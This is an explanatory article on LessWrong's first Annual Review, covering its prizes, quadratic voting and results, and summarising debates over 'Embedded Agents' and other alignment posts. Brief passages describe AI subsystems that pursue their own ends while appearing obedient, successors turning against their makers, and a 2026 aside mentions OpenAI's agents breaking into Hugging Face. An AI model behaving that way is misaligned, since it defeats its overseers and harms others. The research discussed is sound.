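# The prizes of LessWrong's first Annual Review, for posts written in 2018

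## What was the 2018 Review, and what prizes did it offer?

The 2018 Review was the first Annual Review on LessWrong, a discussion site and community blog about reasoning and decision-making, with a strong side interest in artificial intelligence. Between November 2019 and January 2020, the site's team asked users to revisit the posts of 2018 and pick out the best, and offered prizes to the people who had written the posts and to the people who assessed them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started LessWrong in 2009 and seeded it with a long series of daily essays known as the Sequences. By 2015 activity had fallen to a fraction of its earlier level, according to the entry on LessWrong at the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A full-time team relaunched the site on new software in late 2017, so 2018 was its first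 full year after the relaunch. LessWrong now likens the Annual Review to peer review, and had published results for seven of them by February 2026.

LessWrong users vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Each user's karma is the total score of everything they have written, and according to LessWrong's FAQ, the votes of users with more karma count for more. The LessWrong team, the donation-funded staff who run the site, organised the 2018 Review and decided the prizes. They also run the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. The two sites share user accounts, and Alignment Forum posts automatically appear on LessWrong, so technical AI work competed with essays on conversation and social norms in the Review.

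### The case for looking back

Raymond Arnold, a member of the LessWrong team who posts as Raemon, announced the review on 21 November 2019. In *The LessWrong 2018 Review*, Arnold (2019) complained about how the site rewarded authors, which was through comments, votes and citations by other people. He wrote that comments and votes nudge writers towards clickbait and controversy. The valuable posts that draw few comments tend to be the more rigorous ones, because they leave less to criticise and take more effort or expertise to criticise or build on. People mostly forget these posts once they leave the front page. Arnold also pointed out that many posts open with a label such as "thinking out loud". Two years later, such a post may be the best reference on its subject, but its author has had no particular reason to clean it up.

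He gave no figures for any of this. It is his impression from working on the site every day, and it sounds right for most of the internet.

The highest honour at the time was curation, in which the team picks about three posts a week. Arnold did not think that bar very high, but he thought that if the team raised it to "extremely rigorous and extremely useful" they would almost never curate anything. He preferred to leave the bar where it was and add a tier above curation for posts that other people had scrutinised and that, in most cases, their authors had rewritten at least once. He took science as his model, where new ideas go into journals and the ones that turn out to be important and true end up in textbooks. He was unsure how to run such a process. He felt most confident that it should deal with old posts, since a year later one can ask whether an exciting idea has become a useful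 tool.

The Review therefore had three goals. The first was to give authors better long-term rewards and feedback. The second was to produce a "Best of 2018" collection, online and as a printed book, for people who do not follow the site day to day. The book would also give authors a reason to tidy up their posts first, since print is harder to correct than a blog post. The third goal was to create common knowledge of what the community believed about its more controversial posts, so that everyone would know where opinion stood and know that others knew it too. Karma is a poor guide to this because the score is the same whether users upvote a post because they agree that its claims are true and important or because they find its hypothesis exciting.

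### The prize terms

The team would divide $2,000 among the top three to five posts, which it would choose itself. It would give up to $2,000 more for the best reviews in the book, choosing from zero to ten of them. Everyone whose work appeared in the book would receive a copy. Team members could take part as authors and reviewers but could not win any award.

The prize money for authors was thus a fixed sum, worth between $400 and about $667 a post if split evenly. The amount for reviewers was a maximum, and the team could have kept the money if the reviews had turned out badly. Excluding staff had some practical effect, since both Arnold and his colleague Ben Pace, who ran much of the review with him, had posts among the nominees.

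When the reviewing began, Pace (2019), in *The Review Phase*, described the reviewers' prize money a little differently from Arnold. Arnold had promised it to the best reviews printed in the book, while Pace offered $2,000 for the reviews that most helped the team decide what should go into the book. A review that persuaded the editors to drop a post could qualify under Pace's description but not Arnold's, because it would have no post in the book to be printed beside.

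The 2018 Review offered critics as much as authors, partly for reasons Arnold gave in the announcement. He mentioned the usual complaints about academic peer review (it is thankless, its quality varies wildly, and politics gets into it) and wanted to pay directly for reviews that work out how a post could improve and where it fits among other ideas. In January, Arnold (2020) wrote more bluntly in *Please Critique Things for the Review!* that the equal sums were deliberate. He used two terms already in use on the site, "babble" for producing ideas freely and "prune" for cutting them back. He had spent a lot of time defending authors' right to babble, but the 2018 Review was for pruning. He expected it to become one of the main ways the site kept its standards up, and its success would depend on how well the critics did their work.

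### Nominations

From 20 November to 1 December, any user with 1,000 karma could nominate a post from 2018 by leaving a comment on how it had proved useful over the longer term. Arnold did not at first say how many nominations a post would need to advance, but promised to choose a number that would leave 50 to 100 contenders. He soon settled on two, because he saw a substantial difference between one person liking a post enough to say so and two people doing so.

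Users wrote more than 2,000 posts in 2018. According to LessWrong's *LW Team Updates* (2019), a few days after nominations closed, 34 people had made 204 nominations of 98 posts by 49 authors, and 74 posts had the two nominations needed to go forward. The final count was 207 nominations and 75 qualifying posts, less than 4% of the year's total.

Some of the 34 people did far more of this filtering than others. In *Good posts you might want to nominate in the 2018 Review*, Pace reported that he was on track to nominate around 30 posts, or about a seventh of the total. He listed roughly 30 more that he hoped others would nominate. The threshold was two nominations, so one active nominator could get many posts halfway there.

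Pace thought there had been first-rate writing on AI alignment in 2018 but mostly did not feel well placed to nominate it. He later added a note that alignment posts with no bearing on human rationality did not need to go through this process, and that the team would probably find another way to review them. People nominated alignment posts anyway, and 20 of the 75 posts that reached the vote were about AI. In February 2020, Arnold reported in *Reviewing the Review* that some people still felt alignment posts did not quite count, partly because the Alignment Forum is more or less a separate site and partly because ordinary users find the posts hard to follow. He sympathised, but he thought the year's progress on alignment was enough by itself to justify the relaunched LessWrong.

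He had also hoped that nominators would explain in detail why each post was good, but most wrote something brief and saved their fuller thoughts for the next phase.

### Reviews

Reviewing was open to every user, whatever their karma. A review could be a comment or a full post, and Arnold suggested five questions for it:

- How has the post been useful?
- How does it connect to the broader intellectual landscape?
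- Is it epistemically sound, that is, do its evidence and reasoning hold up?
- How could it be improved?
- What further work should people do with it?

Pace also suggested several kinds of review. Reviewers could describe in as much detail as possible how the post had changed their thinking or conduct, check one of its checkable claims, or write something like a good book review, which sets out the author's view of the world and then looks at the same subject from a different one. He was keen for authors to review their own posts with a year and a half of hindsight, even if they only concluded that they had hardly thought about the post since. Within about a week, the organisers began asking reviewers for information that would help others judge whether a post belonged in the book, because asking reviewers to make that judgement themselves had produced less useful material.

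Authors could withdraw a nominated post, or leave it in and warn that they wouldn't have time to revise it, at the risk of a less prominent place in the book. According to Arnold, none withdrew. He wanted a nomination to feel like an invitation to sit with the adults, where close scrutiny is a mark of respect.

The team postponed the deadlines twice. Arnold had planned for reviews until 31 December and a vote in the first week of January. The team moved both deadlines to 13 January, admitting it had been "pretty silly" to expect much work from people travelling for the holidays, and decided to let the two phases overlap. Voting opened on 8 January, and Pace (2020), in *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review*, gave 19 January as the deadline for both votes and reviews. Arnold later recalled that the phases overlapped because the team still wanted more reviews and expected people who came to vote to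 write some, and because voters might want to change their minds after reading a review, or reviewers after seeing the votes.

It seems to have worked on the first count. Users had written 72 reviews when voting opened, and *2018 Review: Voting Results!* (Pace, 2020) reports 120 reviews from 39 users by the end. Two in five reviews therefore arrived after voting began, and anyone who voted early and did not come back never saw them. The original plan also included a safeguard that only posts with at least one review would go to the vote, but all 75 did, and Pace reported only that "most" of them had a review by the close.

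### Early objections

Some of the first comments under the announcement criticized the premise. One reader, who had returned to the site because of an email from the team, looked through the 2018 posts and thought there was nowhere near enough good material for anything called a "Sequence", a word that LessWrong users associate with Yudkowsky's founding essays. A comment elsewhere in the thread more modestly compared the review to an academic journal, which collects valuable ideas without expecting everyone to read them, and the Sequences to a textbook. Another commenter wanted the prizes to be based on a user vote about which reviews had been useful, but the team kept that decision for itself.

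In the thread that began with *Some open questions and meandering thoughts*, a comment on what reviews were for, Zack M. Davis worried about Arnold's phrase "overton-window fights". The Overton window is the range of opinions that people can voice without social penalty, and Davis pointed out that an idea falls outside it by being unpopular, not by being wrong. He said he would worry about a mathematics department whose members talked about a mathematical dispute that way. He wrote that a calculator that gives wrong answers should be renamed or destroyed, and that the same goes for a "rationality community". Ruby, another member of the team, guessed that Arnold had not meant the phrase in that sense. Arnold agreed that this kind of worry was reasonable but doubted that the problem was so serious. He said people should keep using the most accurate calculator available while looking for a better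 one. He thought a better review process quite likely existed, since the team and a couple of outsiders had discussed this one for only about three weeks, but he did not want to redesign it halfway through.

Davis had a point, despite the "I'd rather finish it" replies, because the third goal of the review was to record what a community believes. A vote can show that a claim is popular on LessWrong, but only the reviews could provide evidence about whether it is true, so it was important that people write enough of them.

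By 11 January some users thought there were too few reviews. A commenter called Bendini found the shortage "puzzling and concerning" and suspected that the expected payout and prestige were too small. Ruby replied that 32 people had already written 82 reviews, and that this number of reviewers was equivalent to a fifth or a quarter of the users with 1,000 karma who looked at the site in a typical week or month. Even the optimists on the team, Ruby added, had planned for the possibility of writing all the reviews themselves. This is a fair defence of the turnout but a weaker one of the scrutiny, because 24 of the 82 reviews were by authors on their own posts, which left 58 outside reviews for 75 posts.

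Another commenter estimated that reviewing would pay about $40 an hour if each review took 45 minutes and the team divided the money by time spent. (The division actually gives about $33, or $22 with the final count of 120 reviews.) But the team would not divide the money that way. A few strong reviewers would probably win most of it, the typical reviewer would get nothing, and people who doubted they could impress the judges had good reason not to start. Arnold largely agreed. He had never expected the prizes to work as wages and had meant them to signal how much reviews mattered. He said that perhaps the team should pay reviewers directly or give them a larger share of the prizes, but this was an experiment and they had not wanted to spend too much on it.

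One user declined to take part on principle, arguing that readers should assess ideas for themselves, that trusting curators teaches bad habits, and that useful posts collect citations and stay visible anyway. The reply was that nobody has time to check every post they rely on, so people trust the author, and a post can gather many citations despite a flaw that one or two people could have found in several hours.

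## How did the vote rank the posts, and how reliable was the ranking?

Arnold first planned to end the 2018 Review with a rating, in which users with 1,000 karma would score each post from 1 to 10. The team replaced this with quadratic voting, in which voters get a fixed number of points and each further vote for the same post uses more points than the one before. Pace (2019) argued for the change in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*. He said he had thought about it for a few hours, and he gave readers seven days to change his mind.

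He argued that if every vote uses the same number of points, people do best to put all their votes on their favourite. If each further vote for a post uses more points than the last, another vote for the favourite eventually becomes worth less to them than a first vote for something else. Where they stop shows how much they value one post compared with another, which a plain ranking doesn't show. On a scale from 1 to 10, giving one post a 10 doesn't limit the scores a voter can give to others, so a generous voter can give a 10 to thirty posts. The team also considered ordinary karma voting but thought it gave each person too little room to distinguish between posts.

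The theory comes from economics. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) showed that the price of the next vote rises in proportion to the votes already bought only if the total cost grows with the square of the number of votes. The result is then best for the group as a whole, provided that people value votes in proportion to how much they care about changing the outcome. One commenter doubted that this condition held on LessWrong, because a post would either get into the book or not, and more votes for a post that was already safe would achieve nothing. Its supporters would spend their points elsewhere, and an obvious favourite would score too low. The commenter's example was "Embedded Agency", the series that the post "Embedded Agents" introduces. That post ranked first, so apparently not many of its supporters moved their points elsewhere.

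Jameson Quinn, a voting theorist with a post of his own among the nominees, was also sceptical of quadratic voting. He thought that strategic voting mostly happens when there are factions, and that quadratic voting resists coordination by factions no better than other methods, and possibly worse. He put the chance that it was a bad idea at about 50%. But he found it harder than he had expected to suggest something better, and he ended up calling the Review "nearly the ideal use case", because its voters were nerdy and engaged and there were few factions. He also suggested letting people give simple ratings if they preferred. The team was concerned about complexity too. Pace could fill in a trial ballot in about 20 minutes, but Arnold needed about two hours of heavy work.

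The team also dropped its original plan to ask separately whether a post was useful and whether it was epistemically sound. In *Voting Phase UI*, Arnold, posting as Raemon (2019), expected voters to mix the two judgments however the ballot was worded. A commenter who had tried scoring the posts on both questions had almost always given a post the same score for each. So voters got a single scale, with a box for comments.

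### How a ballot worked

Voters began by sorting posts into five categories: No, Neutral, Good, Important and Crucial. Only the differences between posts mattered, so putting every post in Crucial had the same effect as putting every post in Good. The software then converted the categories into whole numbers of votes, usually using 80 to 90% of each voter's 500 points. Voters could stop there or adjust the numbers themselves until they had used all their points.

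Under the instructions in *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review*, the first vote on a post uses 1 point, the second 2 and the nth n, so n votes on one post use 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2 points. Negative votes use as many points as positive ones. In Pace's example, 5 votes for one post, 8 for another and 1 for a third use 15 + 36 + 1 = 52 points.

A complete ballot on the 75 posts might look like this:

| Votes on each post | Number of posts | Cost of each | Total cost |
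|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 10 | 4 | 55 | 220 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 14 | 3 | 42 |
| 0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| **Total** | **75** | | **500** |

A sixteenth vote for the favourite would use 16 of this voter's points, while 15 points would be enough to raise five posts from 2 votes to 3.

Under the published rule, the most anyone could put on one post was 31 votes, which used 496 points. Some of the later discussion assumed that n votes used n² points, roughly double the actual number, but the results rule that out. Somebody cast −30 on a single post, which used 465 points under the published rule but would have needed 900 under the other, more than any voter had.

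### Turnout and results

Of the 430 eligible users, 59 voted, or about 14%. By Ruby's count, only about 130 of the eligible users visited the site in a typical week and 150 in a typical month, so roughly two in five of the active ones voted. Voters left about 71% of the possible votes at neutral, and the median post had votes from 17 people.

The full list in *2018 Review* begins with these sixteen posts, because two tied for fifteenth place:

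| Rank | Post | Author | About AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Embedded Agents | Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant | Yes |
| 2 | The Rocket Alignment Problem | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes |
| 3 | Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization | Eliezer Yudkowsky | No |
| 4 | Arguments about fast takeoff | Paul Christiano | Yes |
| 5 | The Costly Coordination Mechanism of Common Knowledge | Ben Pace | No |
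| 6 | Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation | Abram Demski | Yes |
| 7 | Anti-social Punishment | Martin Sustrik | No |
| 8 | The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life | Scott Alexander | No |
| 9 | Babble | alkjash | No |
| 10 | The Loudest Alarm Is Probably False | orthonormal | No |
| 11 | The Intelligent Social Web | Valentine | No |
| 12 | Prediction Markets: When Do They Work? | Zvi | No |
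| 13 | Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior | Rohin Shah | Yes |
| 14 | Is Science Slowing Down? | Scott Alexander | No |
| 15= | A voting theory primer for rationalists | Jameson Quinn | No |
| 15= | Robustness to Scale | Scott Garrabrant | Yes |

The team at first left Quinn's primer off the list. He asked whether there was an implicit tie-breaker, and the team then added the primer.

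AI posts made up about a quarter of the nominees but took four of the top six places. The rest of the AI top ten were "Paul's research agenda FAQ", "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated", "Specification gaming examples in AI" and "2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison". Pace was happy for voters to rely on the judgement of people they trusted if they could not assess alignment posts themselves.

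The team also published a ranking that counted only the votes of Alignment Forum users. They singled out the rise of "Are Minimal Circuits Daemon Free?", which asks whether the smallest circuit that does a job can contain an unwanted optimiser. The post missed the AI top ten in the main vote but made the top ten of all posts among Alignment Forum users. One post is weak evidence, but a short technical puzzle is the sort of post that general readers would find hard to value.

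### How much the ranking could move

In *2018 Review*, Pace thought the ranking was accurate to within about ten places. Pace estimated that a post would move that far if its score changed by 10 to 15, and that two or three people voting moderately, or one person with strong feelings, could cause such a change. Ten votes on a post cost 55 points, so one voter with 500 points could have moved nine posts by about ten places each.

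The order was more stable at the top. The first four posts scored 209, 183, 133 and 98, so several voters would have had to change their votes to reorder them.

The vote of −30 went to "Realism about rationality", and by Pace's measure it may have lowered that post by twenty places or more. One commenter suspected an accident, in which perhaps someone had marked only that post, with a No, and the software had scaled this mild opinion up into a huge vote. A member of the team explained that the software limited such scaling and that a lone No could become −6 at most, which means the −30 was deliberate.

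The team made two technical mistakes. For the first half of the voting period, every voter saw the posts in the same order, with the least-nominated first. A user called gjm pointed out that posts near the top would probably get more votes. The team checked, found that 25 to 50% more people had voted on those posts, and began shuffling the list for each voter. Their final estimate was 15 to 30%, perhaps because shuffling in the second half diluted the effect. The most-nominated posts, at the bottom of the list, had drawn as many voters as those at the top, so it was the posts in the middle that got fewer voters.

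Pace thought the effect of the mistakes was "pretty small" next to the other noise, which may be a slight underestimate. For a typical post, 15 to 30% is about three to five voters, and roughly five in six of the non-neutral votes were positive. If two or three moderate votes can move a post ten places, the mistakes could have cost some posts in the middle of the list about ten places.

The other mistake meant that the first negative vote on each post used no points. Pace blamed a simple equation that was off by one for negative numbers. He did not publish it, but n(n+1)/2 produces this error if n is left negative, so a vote of −1 uses no points and a vote of −2 uses 1. The corrected calculation showed that 18 voters had used more points than they were allowed, and the team weakened each of their negative votes by one. A few posts moved by one place, and fewer moved by two or three.

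The team also threw out one ballot on which the voter had spent 10,000 points. The voting page showed the total in red when someone went over 500 but did not stop them. The team had planned to scale down ballots that were slightly over, but scaling this one down would have reduced most of its votes to zero, and they could not tell what the voter would have wanted instead. They decided without knowing who had cast the ballot or which posts it would affect.

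### Voting everything else down

After the results came out, a commenter realised that most voters had probably wasted points. They could have lowered all their votes by one, including the neutral ones, without changing the gaps between posts, which are all that matter in a ranking. Lowering a post from 10 votes to 9 frees 10 points, while lowering a neutral post to −1 uses only 1.

Another commenter illustrated this with a ballot of 50 posts, five of them on 10 votes and the rest on zero. Under the real rule, lowering every post by one vote would save only 5 points, reducing the total from 275 to 270. The commenter's figures were 500 and 450, because the example assumed that n votes take n² points. The saving is larger when votes are spread more widely. The ballot in the table above would save 68 points, or 114 with the free negative votes, and the voter could use those points to give their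 favourites more votes.

Authors also had an incentive to vote down all the competing posts, since they could not vote for their own. The second commenter admitted to subtracting 2 from every vote the software suggested, though pure self-interest would have meant subtracting more. The commenter doubted that anyone else had done the same, and the figures support this, since positive votes outnumbered negative ones by 4.8 to 1. Another voter had noticed the trick but ignored it, reasoning that the team would choose the book's contents anyway and that a few big votes would send them a clearer signal.

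The obvious fix is to shift each ballot so that its votes average zero before calculating how many points it uses. A member of the team was reluctant because they wanted a positive vote to mean that someone liked the post and a negative vote to mean that they didn't. Someone replied that votes stop meaning that anyway if people vote strategically. The question came up again during the 2020 Review, in *Do you want quadratic voting in the final voting phase*, where a commenter argued that giving voters an incentive to give −1 to every post they dislike is good if the aim is to find posts with broad support rather than polarising ones.

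### Karma and prestige

A member of the team offered at least $100 of their own money for the best analyses of the vote, and suggested comparing the results with karma. One user found a correlation of 0.355 between a post's karma and its score in the vote, or 0.425 without one extreme outlier. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell in exact proportion. Even at the higher figure, karma accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in scores.

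Arnold should have hoped for roughly this result, since a vote that reproduced the karma scores would have added no information. But noise also lowers a correlation, and so does comparing only posts that people have already selected as good, so the figure does not show that the vote measured quality better than karma did. The relationship looked fairly steady up to about 150 karma and was unclear above that. One commenter took this as weak evidence that very popular posts collect upvotes because they are already popular. Another pointed out that until June 2018 every karma vote had counted at the user's full strength, which could have inflated some of the highest scores.

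The outlier was "Affordance Widths", a post by an unpopular author, which scored −140. One voter could lower a post's score by at most 31, so at least five people must have voted against it.

Arnold thought the post's main idea was basically true. He would not have put it in the book, because there were better candidates. He could imagine it scoring below zero on its merits, but he did not believe it would have reached −140 if voters had not known who wrote it. He worried that the whole vote had felt more like "ranking posts by prestige" than judging whether they were true or useful, and that the same thing had happened less visibly to other posts. He thought that prestige on LessWrong mostly followed truth and usefulness, but that any post by a similarly unpopular author would probably have fared as badly, however important its ideas.

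He did not blame the voters, who had only one scale for everything they thought about a post. At least one of them had judged whether each post belonged in a "best of 2018" collection, all things considered. Arnold had expected this problem. He had accepted the single scale because the results would confer prestige regardless of the instructions, and he thought that asking voters to ignore that prestige would favour those who did not comply. For the following year, he was interested in a survey that would ask separately whether a post's ideas were important, whether its reasoning was sound and whether it should appear in a book for the public.

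## Who was paid, and for which posts and reviews?

When the results of the vote came out, Pace wrote in *2018 review voting results* that the team would award the prizes "in the coming months". They announced the winners on 2 December 2020, more than ten months after the vote closed. The awards included these:

| Winner | Amount | For |
|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant | $200 each | "Embedded Agents" |
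| Vanessa Kosoy | $300 | Reviews of three posts, one each by Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano |
| Richard Ngo | $50 | Discussion during the Review |
| Rohin Shah | $50 | Discussion during the Review |

This is only a partial list of the winners. Prizes for reviews were $300, $200 or $100, and Kosoy received the top amount. The original terms had not mentioned prizes for discussion.

These five people worked on AI alignment and disagreed with one another. Demski and Garrabrant wanted a theory of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. Ngo doubted that intelligence has a neat theory, while Kosoy was trying to build one. Shah thought people were drawing conclusions about AI from theorems that didn't support them.

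### "Embedded Agents"

*Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) starts with someone who wants to build a robot that will pursue a goal in the real world and learn most of what it needs along the way. The engineering is hard, but Demski and Garrabrant are interested in an earlier problem, that nobody can say even in theory what such a robot would be doing. They explain this with two characters, Alexei and Emmy.

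Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, so he can only be unsure which one he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

Theorists understand players like Alexei well. The standard model is AIXI, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which chooses its action at step *k* like this:

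$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k+\dots+r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that could be the game. *U* runs the program on the player's actions *a*, and a program counts only if it produces the matching observations *o* and rewards *r*. Each extra bit in the program's length ℓ(*q*) halves its weight, so simple games count for more. The square brackets contain the sum of the rewards from now until the final step *m*. The alternating maximums and sums mean that the player picks the best action at each step while allowing for everything the game might send back.

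Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in any world that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself. The agent has to be more computationally powerful than the world it acts in, and Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic".

Emmy is part of the world she wants to change. She is smaller than it and made of the same material, and unlike someone playing a video game, she has no controller separating her from it. Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting difficulties into four problems.

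**Decision theory.** Alexei can feed each possible action into a function and choose the one with the highest score. Emmy's action is one more fact about her world, and only one action happens. If she can prove that she will take action A, she has no obvious way to work out what B would have led to. Ordinary logic doesn't help, because it treats any "if" statement with a false condition as true. "If I take B, I get rich" and "if I take B, I die" would both be true. The problem gets worse if the world contains copies of Emmy, or someone who can reliably predict her.

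**Embedded world-models.** The usual Bayesian account of learning starts with a large set of complete descriptions of the world and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy's head is too small for even one complete description, so the truth is never among her hypotheses, and many of the mathematical guarantees for this kind of learning no longer apply. She also has to be unsure about things that follow from what she already knows, because she hasn't had time to work them out. And she may discover that her goal refers to things that don't exist in the form she imagined.

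**Robust delegation.** Emmy can improve herself or build a smarter successor. She decides what to build, but the successor will be much more intelligent than she is, and she needs it not to use that intelligence against her. The successor has to work out Emmy's goals even though she is, in the authors' words, "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology" (her concepts divide up the world wrongly). Trust is also difficult because, by Löb's theorem, a consistent system of proof cannot establish in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent that relies on proof therefore struggles to trust a successor that reasons the same way, and even more to trust a more powerful one.

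**Subsystem alignment.** An agent that wants to save the world may set up a part of itself to make money, and that part could propose plans that make money by destroying the world. Such a part can also arise by accident, since any search through a rich enough set of possibilities can turn up something that runs its own search for its own ends and would have a reason to look obedient. "Are Minimal Circuits Daemon Free?", which ranked higher when only Alignment Forum users' votes counted, is about a small case of this.

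Demski and Garrabrant warn that the four problems are interconnected. For instance, Emmy can improve herself only because she is made of parts. The post introduces a longer series and offers no solutions or proofs, but it shows that several research problems with intimidating names arise from one simple fact about Emmy.

The whole series also exists as a single text, *Embedded Agency* (2018), as a shorter set of drawings, and as a lightly rewritten paper from early 2019. Demski and Garrabrant substantially revised every version in August 2020, between the vote and the prizes. Arnold had hoped for this kind of rewriting, though the two authors may have had other reasons to do it.

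### An earlier and larger prize

By then the "Embedded Agency" series had already won much more money in the AI Alignment Prize. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose post on prediction markets came twelfth in the Review, ran this competition with Vladimir Slepnev, and Paul Christiano, whose post came fourth, paid for it. Mowshowitz and Slepnev reported in *Announcement* that in the fourth round they received ten entries between July and December 2018 and gave out $20,000. The two first prizes, of $7,500 each, went to "Embedded Agency" and to Alexander Turner for work on AI systems that avoid unnecessary side effects.

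The series won nearly 19 times as much from the AI Alignment Prize as the $400 its introduction won from LessWrong. The comparison is a little unfair, since the larger sum was for the whole series. The two prizes also rewarded different things. Researchers entered the AI Alignment Prize themselves and could write something for it, while the 2018 posts were written before Arnold announced LessWrong's prize in November 2019.

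Several people doubted that the larger prize had produced much new work either. One commenter had lost interest because the winners seemed to be people who would have done the research anyway. Another proposed subtracting any salary or grant that a winner had received for the same work. Demski and Garrabrant were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so under that rule they would probably have received nothing from either prize. But Kosoy thought that without the competition she would probably have written her essay on her research programme much later or not at all.

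Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize with that round because fewer people were entering each time. One of the organisers said nobody does good safety work for a chance at $5,000 and that prestige is a stronger incentive. If that is right, the difference between $7,500 and $400 matters less than it seems, and "Embedded Agents" may have gained more from coming first in the vote than from the money.

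### The argument over "Realism about rationality"

Ngo wrote "Realism about rationality" to explain why he was sceptical of research like Demski and Garrabrant's. He contrasts momentum, which physicists can define with an exact equation and prove things about, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is just as important to biology, but nobody can write down a simple equation for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body and surroundings. Ngo's "realist about rationality" expects intelligence to be like momentum, and so finds it natural to think that there is an ideal theory of decision-making, or that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no visible harm.

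The essay came out of a conversation in which Ngo said he could accept some contradictions in his moral views, since evolution had given him a jumble of intuitions. His friend replied that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime and adopting it as an axiom. Ngo thought morality was more like taste in food.

Kosoy had already debated this with Ngo and stood by nearly everything she had said. In her review she rebuilt her case from scratch instead of answering him point by point. She asked when we should expect a subject to be clean or messy, starting with mathematics and fundamental physics as the cleanest. In *Please Critique Things for the Review!*, Arnold praised her for condensing a long exchange into one digestible comment, and recommended doing the same to people who had already commented on a post and had nothing new to add.

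In a separate exchange with Shah, she guessed that there is a fairly simple, roughly optimal algorithm for general intelligence, which someone could describe in 20 pages with the help of known algorithms for other problems. She expected more complicated improvements to come later. Like Ngo, she argued by analogy, saying that algorithms for most natural problems look like this.

Demski also reviewed the essay and disliked it. He thought Ngo had attacked a position few people held. Demski believed that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but he didn't see why that should count against studying it, since biologists study fitness without worrying about how real it is. He compared MIRI researchers to people telling biologists that they should want a theory of evolution.

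Ngo's reply was much clearer than his essay. He distinguished learning how something works from learning what it is. For example, people worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew that electricity was a flow of electrons. He had assumed that MIRI was studying how intelligence works, and now thought they were trying to find out what it is. He still objected that they were doing so by imagining perfect intelligence. "Perfect fitness" makes no sense even to someone who knows the theory of evolution, and perfect rationality might not either.

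Demski partly agreed, but said his own work was about bringing the ideal of a perfect reasoner "down to Earth", with limited computing power and a place in the physical world. Ngo doubted that this would get far if the ideal itself was incoherent. Their disagreement bears directly on "Embedded Agents", where Demski and Garrabrant want to understand Emmy in the way they already understand Alexei.

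Shah asked Demski how all this related to making AI safe. MIRI's research seemed to him to depend on believing that people can learn more about ideal reasoners, that this will help them build AI they understand better, and that it will happen soon enough to matter. The best argument he could find for being so confident was realism about rationality. Demski thought they disagreed mostly about the timing and about how hopeless the current ways of building AI were. Another participant concluded that people in much of the thread had misunderstood each other. Shah had been asking whether a theory of rationality would be any more solid than a theory of liberalism, while Demski had in mind something closer to biology.

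One voter cast 30 votes against this post, and even the people who learned most from the discussion thought the essay put its point badly. In a later comment, Ngo wrote that he had come to endorse something very close to the realism he had criticised, and would treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### Kosoy's other two reviews

Shah's "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior" is about a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if someone's choices between gambles obey a few simple rules, those choices maximise the expected value of some "utility function", which gives each outcome a score. Shah thought that many readers had concluded from this that any sufficiently intelligent AI must pursue goals in the way that makes people worry about AI.

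A user called Brangus, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, summarised Shah's argument that maximising a utility function doesn't make something goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does and 0 to every other history. Brangus accepted the logic but thought Shah had missed a connection between the theorem and goals.

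Kosoy agreed that the theorem doesn't produce goals, and thought it worth correcting anyone who believed otherwise. But she didn't think Yudkowsky, one of Shah's targets, had claimed it does. She read him as saying that expected utility is the right mathematics for describing an agent that already has goals. She also rejected the lesson she thought Shah was drawing, that people should build AI without goals. Powerful agents with goals are the main danger, she wrote, but they may also be the best defence against other such agents, because a defence needs long and sophisticated plans. She concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions than von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

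Shah replied that he didn't hold the view Kosoy attributed to him, or at least no longer did. They then discussed whether something can plan without having goals of its own. Shah's example was Google Maps, which finds good routes without seeking power. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works inside a model that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system builds its own model of the world and would notice that power is useful. She also didn't think it would be much safer to have a human carry out the plans, because a human who blindly follows a plan they can't understand is just an extension of the machine.

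Kosoy's review is the more useful one because she accepted the proof and then asked what followed from it. Shah's narrow point held up. Shah's colleague Daniel Filan had recommended the post for the book partly because he expected it to prompt better arguments from people who disagreed, and the debate did continue. A few months after the prizes, Grace (2021) set out to rebut Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

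The dispute continued in 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A commenter argued that Shah had missed how the original argument worked. In that argument, someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with, three cents poorer. The commenter said that training an AI to get results would remove such habits, along with any odd preference for trading in circles. The reply was that this may well be true, but that the premise that the AI cares about outcomes then comes from training, and Shah had said the theorem couldn't supply it.

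Christiano's "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" proposes calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The AI still counts as aligned if it misunderstands the person or is wrong about the world. A hostile AI locked in a secure box is not aligned, even if it can do no harm. Christiano had no strong view on whether "alignment" was the best name, but he wanted some name for the problem of getting an AI to try to do what people want, to keep it separate from problems such as finding out what they want.

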